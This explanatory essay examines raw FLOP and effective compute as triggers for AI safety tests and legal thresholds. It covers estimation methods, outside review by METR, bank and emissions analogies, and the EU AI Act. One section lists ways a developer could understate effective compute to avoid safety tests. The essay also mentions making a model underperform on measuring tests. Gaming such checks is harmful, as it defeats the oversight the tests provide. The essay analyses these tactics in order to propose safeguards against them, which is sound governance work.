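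Even without a cloud provider's records, outsiders can often estimate raw FLOP from what a developer has said about its hardware or its model. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, works through several cases. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI reported that training took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed a common number format, in which a V100 can perform 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and 30% utilisation:

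2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50% utilisation, the top of the range that Epoch AI considers typical for large runs, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22. So the missing utilisation figure changes the estimate by less than a factor of two. An unreported number format can matter more. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained on one V100 for a week, and the unknown format could change its estimate fourfold.

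Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the architecture when it can, because that avoids guessing the utilisation. The paper that introduced the transformer gave the size of every layer, the amount of text in each training step and the number of steps. Epoch AI calculates about 7 × 10^18 FLOP from these figures. For GPT-4, Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports of the chips used and the length of the run.

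Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three classes, each with a 90% confidence interval:

- "Confident" estimates are accurate to within a factor of 3 in either direction.
- "Likely" estimates are accurate to within a factor of 10.
- "Speculative" estimates, including the one for GPT-4, are accurate to within a factor of 31.

A speculative estimate of 10^25 FLOP could therefore mean anything from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26. That range is too wide to show whether a model is above or below most legal thresholds. A confident estimate of 10^26 FLOP, however, is enough to show that a model is above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

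Comparing two models is harder, because both estimates may be wrong. If both are in the confident class and their errors are independent, the ratio between them is accurate only to within a factor of about 4.7. An estimated eightfold rise in training compute could then be anything from 1.7-fold to 38-fold, so it would not contradict the developer's claim of a 3.2-fold rise in effective compute.

Electricity use provides another check. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, and by Epoch AI's figures the rest of the server and the building roughly double that. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts can run about 73,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day and reach 10^26 in 40 days. The electricity supplier knows how much power the site uses, so a developer couldn't easily claim to have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in that time at a much smaller site.

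Power and chip records show how much computing a site could have done, but not what the computing was for. The developer may have used the same chips to train one large model, run hundreds of small experiments or answer customers' questions. Final training runs use only a minority of the compute that developers use for research, so an outsider would need the developer's logs to divide up the total. Those logs would also have to show how much compute went into reinforcement learning, which may use chips less efficiently than pre-training.

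A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to confirm its figures. Barnett also describes several ways that chip tracking could fail altogether. Smuggled chips may have no formal records, governments may refuse to open military data centres to inspectors, and better methods of distributed training could let a developer split a run across many small sites. For now, most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes it much easier to track. The weaknesses in chip tracking matter a great deal for a treaty that limits AI development, but less for checking a well-known company that trains at large, conspicuous sites.

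For developers that disclose almost nothing, Epoch AI also estimates a model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. This is close to an effective-compute calculation with the average developer as the baseline, so it can't reveal the algorithmic multiplier. If a developer's methods were three times as efficient as those of the comparison models, the estimate of its raw FLOP would be three times too high. Epoch AI therefore advises leaving these estimates out of any study of how test scores depend on compute.

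### What the finished model reveals

Once a developer releases a model, anyone can run public tests on it and compare it with its predecessor. This is usually enough to rank the two. It may also expose a badly wrong claim, such as a claim of no rise in effective compute for a model that does far better on every test.

Public evidence is rarely enough to settle whether effective compute rose more or less than fourfold. Suppose the old model scores 70% on MMLU-Pro and the new one 80%. With the slope of 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues found for that benchmark, the scores imply a 4.8-fold rise, and an outsider could object that the developer had missed its trigger. The developer could reply that its own models improve faster with compute. If its slope were 1.07, the same scores would imply a 3.2-fold rise. The outsider would need the developer's private curve to refute this.

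Measuring loss would avoid some problems with benchmarks, but it requires the probability the model assigned to each token. Companies that sell access to a model often provide only the text it writes. They also usually sell the post-trained version. Fine-tuning a model to hold conversations changes how well it predicts ordinary text, so its loss may differ from that of the pre-trained model the developer measured. If a developer publishes the weights, outsiders can calculate the loss on any text they like, but they still don't have the developer's curve.

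Outsiders could train their own reference models. The four-model ladder described earlier would cost very roughly $800,000 at Heim and Koessler's price for computation. It would give a useful second estimate from a different baseline, but it wouldn't show whether the developer calculated its own figure correctly.

An outsider also can't tell from a released model what happened during training. In the earlier example of a run that ended at 16 times the effective compute of the last tested model, the fourfold trigger required two rounds of tests along the way. The outsider can't tell whether the developer ran them on time, ran them late or skipped the first, or whether it calculated effective compute for the model it released or for a weaker version from a few weeks earlier. If the developer uses a model only inside the company, outsiders may not know that it exists.

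### What a published multiplier gives away

The developer could publish its figures, but Heim and Koessler warn that publishing effective compute together with training compute could reveal a company's algorithmic progress and intensify competition.

Suppose a company announces that effective compute rose 3.2-fold and that training compute doubled. A rival can divide the first number by the second and learn that the company's methods became 1.6 times as efficient. After three or four models, the rival can see whether those gains are speeding up or running out. Even without knowing what the new methods are, it learns that a gain of that size is possible, which helps it decide whether to spend its money on research or on more chips. If the company publishes only the rise in effective compute, the rival has to estimate training compute from outside, and its answer could easily be wrong by a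 factor of five.

Unfortunately, a checker does the same division to judge whether the claim is plausible, so the two figures that would help the checker most are also the most useful to a rival.

A company can avoid revealing much to rivals by stating only whether a model has reached the trigger, as Anthropic did when it reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was below the fourfold trigger. Readers still learn whether the policy required tests, but an outsider who doubts the statement has no calculation to examine.

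### What reviewers see

A trusted reviewer may be able to see evidence that the public can't. The clearest example so far is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were very unlikely to sabotage important work in ways that led to a later catastrophe. Part of its case was that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR received the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, interviewed employees, and asked how Anthropic had calculated the rise in effective compute between models.

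Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the rise, and METR recommended summarising this evidence for the public. The public could read nearly all of the argument, but the final report disclosed that Anthropic had shared an estimate and left out the figure. METR agreed that Anthropic was right to withhold it. But METR also said that the estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 were the only redactions that affected its assessment of Anthropic's claims.

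METR agreed with a conclusion that rested partly on Anthropic's estimate, but this confirms the estimate less strongly than recalculating it would. When METR announced the review, it acknowledged that it had assumed good faith on many of Anthropic's claims and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the process. METR's methods did work against honest mistakes, as when its questions led Anthropic to discover a misunderstanding among Anthropic staff about whether the company's training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

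No outsider seems to have published a recalculation of any developer's effective-compute figure. The people who questioned Anthropic's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 couldn't establish whether the company had used the output or input reading. METR's November 2026 finding about Anthropic's pace of progress came closer to an independent measurement, but it relied on the company's capability index and didn't test a claim about effective compute.

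Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with developers in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claims about the risks of automated AI research. It objected to the small sample in a staff survey, the wording and framing of the questions, and the weight Anthropic put on the answers. METR could make these objections because it knew how the survey worked. It would have had much less to criticise in an effective-compute figure reported without the underlying curve or test data.

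Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than outside evaluators had received in earlier projects.

### Outside review under Anthropic's current policy

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer of its Risk Reports sees the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights, can expect answers to some follow-up questions, and has 30 days to publish a commentary. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people who work on the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They may publish criticism of the report or of the company's conduct, but not confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

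Those limits would make a dispute over effective compute hard to follow. A reviewer that believed a reported 3.2-fold rise was really fivefold could say Anthropic's estimate was too low. But it probably couldn't publish the calculation, because the reference recipe and perhaps the multiplier would count as confidential. Readers would have to decide which organisation they trusted more.

Anthropic must arrange a full outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report is "significantly redacted". The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee it, can also request one. Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, but it based that decision on future models, so a Risk Report on existing models might still not require an outside review.

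The condition about redactions leaves a larger gap. METR noted that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report contained no specific redactions for it to comment on, yet relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. A calculation that Anthropic leaves out of the report can't count as a redaction. Anthropic's list of what a Risk Report must contain doesn't mention effective compute, so a reviewer could read an entire report without finding the figure or the evidence for it.

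Testing a model before release, as the UK's AI Safety Institute did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, can uncover dangerous abilities but doesn't reveal the developer's reference curve. An evaluator working inside the company could watch the loss during training and notice when a model passed the fourfold threshold, but only if the company also shared that curve and the test data.

Anthropic also plans to commission an outside audit about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Under the old policy, such an auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic calculated a rise in effective compute before deciding not to run full tests, without assessing whether the figure was correct.

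The company's own staff may be better placed to notice a wrong figure. Anthropic promises to share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously. It also promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. This helps, but only if one of those employees knows how the company calculated the figure. In 2024, Anthropic itself disclosed the late tests and the unsupported sixfold buffer after reviewing its own compliance.

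## Incentives to report a low figure

A developer that wants to skip a round of safety tests could report a small rise in effective compute, and outsiders would have little chance of proving it wrong. How likely a developer is to do this depends mostly on what it would gain and what it would risk.

### The argument and its premises

The case for expecting low figures has four premises:

1. Developers calculate their own effective compute.
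2. Crossing a trigger costs them time and money.
3. The method leaves room for choice.
4. Nobody outside the company can check the result.

If all four are true, reported figures should tend to be too low, especially when the true figure is just above a trigger. A developer whose model has 4.5 times the effective compute of the last tested model can avoid the tests with a small adjustment, while a developer at 15 times would need a much larger one.

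Developers take their own measurements, but people within a company can have different incentives. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, specialist staff assess the risks, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. The chief executive has to care about the release date, which may matter little to the specialists.

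The burden of crossing a trigger is easy to exaggerate. Anthropic's fourfold trigger required a round of tests, which might take weeks of staff time, but training could continue in the meantime. The burden is greater if the tests delay a release. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a single week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners.

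A bad test result can burden a company far more than running the test. Under Anthropic's older policy, a model that crossed one of the higher capability thresholds would have needed security that the company didn't expect to have ready, so Anthropic would have had to slow down or pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wished it weren't in that position. He was writing about capability thresholds, not effective compute. But some of the same pressure probably applies to the effective-compute level that triggers testing, because a company that reports a low figure can avoid the tests that would reveal a dangerous ability.

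The method leaves room for choice, and the public can't check the result, though a reviewer with inside access might catch a serious error. There is therefore reason to expect that developers will tend to report low figures, but not that they always will. We could look for this tendency by counting whether developers report more rises between 3.5 and 4 than between 4 and 4.5, but they publish too few figures for the count to be informative.

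### Five ways to get a lower figure

Suppose a careful measurement would put a new model at five times the effective compute of the last one tested. It averages two tests on a logarithmic scale, one implying a 3.5-fold rise and the other a 7.1-fold rise. Any of the following choices would bring the figure below a fourfold trigger:

| Choice | Reported rise | Possible justification |
|---|---|---|
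| Use only the test with the smaller gain | 3.5× | The other test is unrepresentative |
| Add a third test on which both models score 98% | 2.9× | More tests cover more abilities |
| Switch to a newer baseline with a slope of 0.12 instead of 0.097 | 3.7× | The old recipe is out of date |
| Count a twofold gain as post-training | 2.5× | The policy covers only pre-training |
| Measure the model three-quarters of the way through training | 3.8× | Staff need the result before the run ends |

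The third test is saturated, so it shows no difference between the models and lowers the average. The figure for the early measurement assumes that effective compute rises in proportion to the compute used. The real gap may be larger, because developers often lower the learning rate near the end of a training run, which makes the loss fall quickly.

A developer can move a gain into post-training just by changing when the model sees certain data. For example, it could include worked mathematics solutions in the last stage of pre-training or save them for fine-tuning. The finished model might be about equally capable either way, but under Anthropic's 2025 definition its effective compute would be lower if the solutions were saved for fine-tuning, and the gain would count only towards the six-month rule.

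A developer can use several small adjustments instead of one large one. Three choices that each lower the figure by 8% would turn a fivefold rise into a 3.9-fold one, and a reviewer would probably find each choice reasonable.

### Honest uncertainty and deception

Each justification in the table could be sincere. A developer deceives people if it believes one figure and reports another, or if it hides results it knows readers would want to see. But it can also reach a low figure by resolving every honest doubt in its own favour.

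Suppose the true rise is 4.5-fold, and a developer has five equally good ways to calculate it, each typically off by a factor of about 1.3 in either direction. If the developer chose one method in advance, it would get a result below four about a third of the time. If it tried all five and reported the lowest result, and the errors were independent, it would report a figure below four about 86% of the time. The staff might sincerely believe they had settled on the best method, because people tend to look harder for mistakes in results they dislike than in results they hoped for.

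California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following their own safety policies, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that chose the lowest of five defensible figures would therefore have a good chance of avoiding any penalty, whereas one that invented a figure could face a serious one.

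### Reasons to report an accurate figure

Developers also have a reason to report high figures, because they want customers and investors to believe that each model is a big improvement. But they can advertise the improvement with benchmark scores and still report a modest rise in effective compute. Anthropic publicised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's large gain in coding while judging the model to be below the fourfold trigger. The wish to advertise discourages developers from reporting a low figure only if investors and safety staff use the same figure.

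Employees may object to a misleading figure, particularly if they joined the company because of its safety promises. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalls Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. Employees with that attitude would be reluctant to go along with a lie, but they could do less about a debatable choice of baseline, and many of them may never see the calculation.

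A developer also wants to know its own risks, since a low figure would do it no good if one of its models helped someone commit a terrible crime. This gives it a strong reason to calculate effective compute accurately for internal use, but a weaker reason to publish the result or let it delay a release. The internal figure can still be too low if the staff have fooled themselves.

These incentives outweigh the temptation to report low when

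saving from a low figure < chance of discovery × cost of discovery

If a three-week delay would cost a company $200 million and a scandal over an invented figure would cost it $5 billion, lying would be profitable only if the chance of discovery were below 4%. Several people would have to know about the lie, and any of them could leave and talk, so lying looks unprofitable. A company that instead chose whichever reasonable method gave the lowest figure would risk little more than criticism if discovered. The incentives against underreporting are therefore probably strong enough to deter most lies, but much too weak to stop companies from favoring methods that give low figures.

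In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which shows that a company will sometimes report an unwelcome result. By then, meeting the threshold had few binding consequences under the company's policy, and the company was preparing to sell shares. Investors can sue companies that leave serious risks out of a prospectus. Both conditions favoured disclosure, so the announcement is weaker evidence of what a developer would do if reporting such a result meant a long pause.

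### Banks' risk models

Banks provide some of the best evidence on how companies behave when they measure themselves for a regulator. A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses if borrowers don't repay. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

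In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied German banks that used their own risk models to determine capital requirements. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined its capital for some loans but not for others. The researchers could therefore compare estimates for the same firm in the same year. The estimated probability of default was 22–29% lower where it determined capital, although actual losses on those loans were similar or higher. By a rough calculation, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the loans covered by their models if the rules had used actual default rates.

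The banks charged higher interest on these loans, so they may well have known the loans were risky. But Behn and colleagues found no sign that staff simply edited the numbers, since estimates for existing loans didn't change significantly when the loans moved to the new rules. The worst estimates were for new loans. By 2010, the underestimate was about one percentage point larger for loans issued in the year after the reform than for loans issued in the year before it. The models seem to have become less accurate once capital requirements depended on them. Banks that were short of capital also underestimated risk by more, as did banks under a version of the rules that let them estimate more of the inputs themselves.

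Banks also report how much they might lose from trading. Regulators ask for a daily loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100, or about 0.63 times a quarter. A risky bank should report a larger number than a cautious one, but if both report honestly, their losses should exceed those numbers equally often. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, examined 497 quarterly records from large American, European and Canadian institutions between 2002 and 2013. A fall of one standard deviation in a bank's capital led to its losses exceeding the reported number 1.17 more times in the next quarter, more than twice the average of 0.54.

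That average is slightly below the expected 0.63, so the banks look honest overall. But they averaged only 0.09 breaches a quarter in 2002–2006 and 1.52 in 2007–2009, during the financial crisis. Some of the increase must have come from market volatility, so the researchers compared banks within the same quarter. Their results suggest that under-reporting was worst when accurate figures mattered most. An AI developer might likewise report accurate figures for years while tests are cheap, then report a low one when a competitor is about to overtake it.

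Rules with a sharp cut-off have produced similar behaviour. Regulators become stricter once a bank has had five breaches in a year. Begley and colleagues found that banks just over this cut-off had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just under it, perhaps because they had already incurred much of the penalty and had less to lose. *Limitations of Implementing an Expected Credit Loss Model* (Bischof, Haselmann and colleagues, 2022) examines an accounting rule that ties the money a bank sets aside for losses to whether its own rating of a borrower is above a certain grade. Banks that had to adopt the rule gave better ratings to the same borrowers.

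The freedom to choose a method also seems to affect what gets reported. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* finds that, among banks lending jointly to one borrower, those with less capital report lower risk. The effect is stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, which outsiders presumably find harder to assess, and effective compute is at least as opaque as those loans.

The pattern probably applies to AI too, since companies in both industries measure themselves, have discretion over the method and save money if the result is low. A bias of 22–29% would turn a fivefold rise into one of about 3.5 to 3.9. But we shouldn't expect the bias to be the same size, because banks saved capital on every loan for as long as it lasted, whereas an AI developer below a trigger avoids only one round of tests. A low figure would also be harder to detect in AI. Researchers caught the banks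 because borrowers later defaulted and several banks had rated the same firm, but usually only one company calculates a model's effective compute, and no later event shows that its figure was wrong. Supervisors had approved the German banks' models in advance, so a regulator's approval may not be enough to prevent the problem.

### Car emissions tests

Carmakers have manipulated test results both by deception and by legal means. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the deception by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

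Carmakers also lowered their official carbon dioxide figures in ways the rules mostly allowed, such as testing cars with favourable tyres and fully charged batteries. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated that real emissions from new European cars were about 9% above the official figures in 2001 and 42% above in 2015.

The carbon dioxide figures are the closer parallel to effective compute. Each carmaker could defend how it prepared its cars for the test, and the gap between test and road figures grew as tougher limits made low figures more valuable. However, anyone with the right equipment could drive a car and measure its emissions. Outsiders can't measure effective compute this way from a released AI model, because the figure also depends on a reference curve that only the developer has.

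### Documented cases at AI companies

There is much less evidence about AI companies. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic disclosed the late round of tests and also said that it had replaced the example tasks its policy gave for testing autonomy without updating the policy. It said the new tasks measured autonomy better. This reason and its explanation for the delay are both plausible, but we would also expect them from a company resolving doubts in its own favour. Anthropic was judging its own lapses, and it found that all of them posed minimal risk.

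In the dispute over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, critics came closest to alleging that a developer's effective-compute figure was too low, but they mainly questioned the metric and the size of the trigger. None of these cases shows that Anthropic deliberately understated anything, and the company volunteered most of the information about its lapses. But a skilful understatement would leave almost no public evidence, so the lack of proof is only weakly reassuring.

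In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Reaching that level would have obliged the company to explain how it was managing the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report anyway, so it had much less to gain from concluding that the model was below that level.

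A developer that finds a rule too restrictive can also change it openly. Anthropic did this in February 2026, and in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi examines how far the company broke earlier promises. Williams and Freund think it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow. This seems right, because outsiders can criticise a company for openly weakening a rule, but would probably never learn that it had met the old rule by choosing convenient tests.

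### Remedies inside a company

A developer can remove most of its freedom to favor a low figure by fixing its method before it trains the model. It would write down the tests, their weights, the baseline and the point in training at which it will measure. When the method becomes outdated, as Anthropic's example tasks did, the developer can calculate one model's figure with both the old and new methods before switching. If either figure is above the trigger, it runs the full tests. Staff can then improve the method, but they gain nothing by timing the change to suit a particular model.

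The people who calculate the figure also shouldn't be the ones who want to release the model. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about developing and deploying models, interprets the policy when it is unclear, and receives reports of possible violations. Anthropic partly offsets this concentration of power by letting staff report to another executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and by sending complaints about the officer to at least one board member. A stronger rule would let executives add tests but never cancel tests that staff consider necessary. Separating the roles has limits, because the people who calculate the figure may also own shares in the company.

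Acting on the upper end of a range, as suggested earlier for combining several tests, would also mean that less precise measurements led to more testing, the reverse of the usual effect of uncertainty. If a typical error is a factor of 1.3, a developer that wants to be 95% sure of catching a fourfold rise has to test when it measures a 2.6-fold rise. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, it would test about every four months instead of every six. The developer would then be tempted to overstate the precision of its measurements, so it should base the width of the range on its past errors.

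Karnofsky suggests reducing the temptation. He expects companies to assess risks more honestly when an unwelcome conclusion doesn't automatically bring severe self-imposed consequences. This is plausible, and the banking evidence supports it, since banks under-reported most when they had the most to gain. But a trigger with no consequences wouldn't protect anyone. It makes more sense to keep the requirement to test and make the tests easy enough that avoiding them isn't worth the trouble.

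Bank regulators also penalise banks whose risk estimates later prove too low. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) models how a regulator could set capital requirements and penalties together, so that a bank does better by reporting its true risk than by holding less capital and being penalised later. Under the existing rules for trading risk, a bank's capital requirement rises by up to a third if its losses exceed its risk estimate too often. A developer could adopt a similar rule by adding a penalty to the LessWrong commenter's proposal for predicting test results. If a model did much better than its effective compute had suggested, the developer would lower its trigger for full tests from fourfold to threefold for the next few models. It would also have to run the full tests on some randomly chosen models below the trigger, because otherwise a model with a low enough figure would never get the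 tests that could show the figure was wrong.

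## Raw FLOP or effective compute as a legal trigger

Raw FLOP is a better measure than effective compute for deciding which models a law covers, because a developer can calculate it before training and a regulator can check it afterwards. This matters more for a law than for a company's voluntary testing policy, because a law also has to work for developers that would rather avoid it, and their lawyers will dispute any figure that is open to dispute. Effective compute tracks a model's ability more closely, but its best legal use is probably to help a regulator decide where to set the raw FLOP threshold.

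### What a legal trigger has to do

A number that brings a model under a law should meet five requirements, and neither measure fully meets them all.

| Requirement | Raw FLOP | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can know it before training | Yes, approximately | Only as a forecast |
| Competent measurers get the same answer | Mostly, once the rules say what to count | Only if the law fixes the tests, their weights and the baseline |
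| It is cheap to apply | Yes | No, unless someone else supplies the reference curve |
| It is hard to game | Fairly | Less so |
| It follows risk | Roughly, and less well as methods improve | Better, if the tests are relevant |

Some legal duties begin before the model exists. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate its training compute before it starts the main pre-training run. If the estimate is over the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If the threshold were set in effective compute, the developer would have to guess how well its new methods will work. Suppose a law sets the threshold at 10^26, and a developer plans a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP with an expected multiplier of 1.8, which gives an effective compute of 9 × 10^25. If the multiplier turns out to be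 2.4, the finished model is at 1.2 × 10^26, and the developer has trained a covered model without the precautions that the law required during training.

Consistency matters most when a regulator wants to fine a developer. The two sides might disagree about how heavily the chips were used, but their raw FLOP figures would probably differ by only tens of per cent. If the threshold used effective compute, the developer could hire an expert who chose a different baseline or gave less weight to code. The expert's figure could be half the regulator's without containing a mistake, and a court would have no obvious way to choose between them.

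Raw FLOP is also easy to calculate, since developers already estimate it when they plan a run. Measuring effective compute would require the four reference models described earlier, which would add only about 1% to the compute for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, but about 11% for one trained with 10^25. A small company might have to use that much extra compute just to find out that the law didn't apply to it.

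To game a raw FLOP threshold, a developer has to hide compute or use less of it. In the first version of Heim and Koessler's paper, which Heim wrote alone, he considers a developer that splits a run among several cloud providers so that each sees only part of it. If the threshold is just above today's largest models and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, the developer would need more than ten providers with enough spare chips, and it would have to keep all of them from noticing. That would be difficult, but a company with its own data centres wouldn't need to split the run. A more realistic worry, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also raises, is that companies will find creative ways to count compute. Effective compute leaves more room for this, and a developer could also make a model do badly on the tests that determine the figure while the model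 keeps the abilities those tests were meant to detect.

Heim and Koessler give both measures a preliminary rating on seven features. Effective compute rates better on two: it correlates better with risk, and a threshold based on it would need updating less often. Raw FLOP rates better on the other five. This count proves little, since a measure unrelated to risk would be useless however easy it was to measure. But raw FLOP is somewhat related to risk, and a crude filter is acceptable if better tests follow it.

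### The case for raw FLOP

Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which models to inspect, and mostly use tests to choose safeguards. Heim reasons that companies need to know in advance whether a law covers them, while their duties can depend on less clear-cut evidence. He compares compute thresholds to rules that apply to vehicles above 3.5 tonnes. A lorry's owner can look up its weight, even though weight is a poor guide to how dangerous that particular lorry is.

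He also sees an advantage in compute being a crude measure. Tests for dangerous abilities cover only the dangers someone thought of. A high FLOP count shows that a lot of computation went into a model, which is a reason for caution about abilities nobody has tested for. Effective compute would share this advantage if it were calculated from loss on a broad range of text, but less so if it were calculated from a few benchmarks chosen for known risks, as Anthropic planned.

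In an FAQ in that first version, Heim advises against using effective compute as a regulatory measure for now. His reasons include the lack of an agreed performance metric and the possibility that regulators may lack the technical skill to assess a model's effective compute. He instead recommends raw FLOP thresholds that government agencies review regularly. The later version, written with Koessler, keeps this advice but also calls effective compute a highly promising subject for research. It suggests that effective compute could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance if there were a standard set of benchmarks.

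One of Heim's objections is much easier to answer than those about timing and measurement. He argues that effective compute implies holding models to the same level of performance year after year, which may not make sense. If companies use AI to fix flaws in their software, a model that could cause serious damage today might be fairly harmless in three years, and the threshold should rise. This is a good reason not to fix any threshold permanently, but it isn't much of a reason to prefer one unit to the other, because a legislature could raise an effective-compute threshold as easily as a raw one.

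*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* considers tying effective compute to a particular year, as economists do when they adjust prices for inflation. A law could cover models above "10^25 FLOP at 2023 levels", and nobody would need to amend it as methods improved. The article's objection is that there is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment. A price index applies one average to everybody, but a model's effective compute depends on the methods of the company that trained it, so a law could either adjust its number by the average gain across the field or measure every model separately. Adjusting by the average amounts to a raw FLOP threshold that falls over time, so most of the practical objections apply only to measuring every model.

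### The case for effective compute

The argument for effective compute is that a legal threshold should track the risk it is meant to control as closely as possible. A model trained after a large improvement in algorithms can be much more capable than an earlier model trained with the same FLOP. A rule based on raw FLOP treats the two alike, and may cover a harmless model while missing a dangerous one.

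Effective compute based on loss seems to be a better guide to risk than Heim and Koessler suggest. They write that it is only as good a guide as training compute. But if a developer improves its methods and trains a second model with the same FLOP, the second model will have a lower loss. Effective compute would reflect that improvement and raw FLOP would not, although loss is still an imperfect guide to danger.

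A stronger reply is that neither measure shows where the danger begins. Nobody knows what a model trained with 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP will be able to do, and adjusting those figures for efficiency doesn't help much. A dangerous ability might also appear within a single fourfold increase in compute, with no sign of it in the smaller model. An effective-compute threshold could therefore be arbitrary even if effective compute is measured precisely.

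This is right when a law passes, but less so afterwards. Suppose the drafters could be wrong about the dangerous level by a factor of ten. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a fixed raw FLOP threshold drifts by a factor of nine in two years, which is almost as large as the original uncertainty, and by a factor of 81 in four years, which is far larger. An effective-compute threshold would keep its original error, but that error wouldn't grow. The case for using effective compute therefore depends on how often a regulator can update the raw number. With yearly updates, the drift would never be much more than threefold.

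### Three models near a threshold of 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and three companies each train a model. Company A uses the reference recipe, company B's methods are three times as efficient, and company C's are ten times as efficient.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiplier | Effective compute (FLOP) | Raw threshold of 10^26 | Effective threshold of 10^26 | Effective threshold of 3 × 10^26 |
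|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| B | 6 × 10^25 | 3 | 1.8 × 10^26 | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| C | 4 × 10^25 | 10 | 4 × 10^26 | Missed | Covered | Covered |

The raw threshold covers only model A, the least capable of the three, and misses model C, the most capable. This mismatch is the best argument for effective compute, and counting operations more carefully would not fix it.

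But if the legislature changed the unit and kept the number, the law would cover many more companies. For a company with C's methods, an effective threshold of 10^26 is the same as a raw threshold of 10^25, and a training run of that size costs about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's price. To cover only the most advanced models, the legislature would have to raise the number too. At 3 × 10^26, the effective threshold covers only C, the reverse of the result with raw FLOP.

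Measurement error makes the comparison less favourable to effective compute. If an honest estimate can be off by a factor of two, company B could report anything from 9 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^26, so it could reasonably conclude that an effective threshold of 10^26 doesn't apply. So could the developer of any model with a true figure below 2 × 10^26. With the 30% error margin that the EU allows, company A could also stay below the raw FLOP threshold by reporting as little as 9.2 × 10^25, but this is possible only for models below 1.3 × 10^26.

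The choice of baseline could change which models exceed the threshold. If the law used company B's recipe as the baseline, all three effective-compute figures would fall by two-thirds, and only model C, at 1.3 × 10^26, would still be above 10^26. Companies would therefore lobby over the baseline as well as the threshold.

### How the EU's threshold works

The EU's AI Act uses raw FLOP only as a presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model presents "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes it does if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them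 with fines since August 2026.

The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms. It can do this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new round of legislation. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission says that this level is not fixed. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the threshold is updated so that it keeps singling out the most advanced models. If leading developers use efficiency gains to build larger and better models, that purpose could require a higher threshold, even though better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

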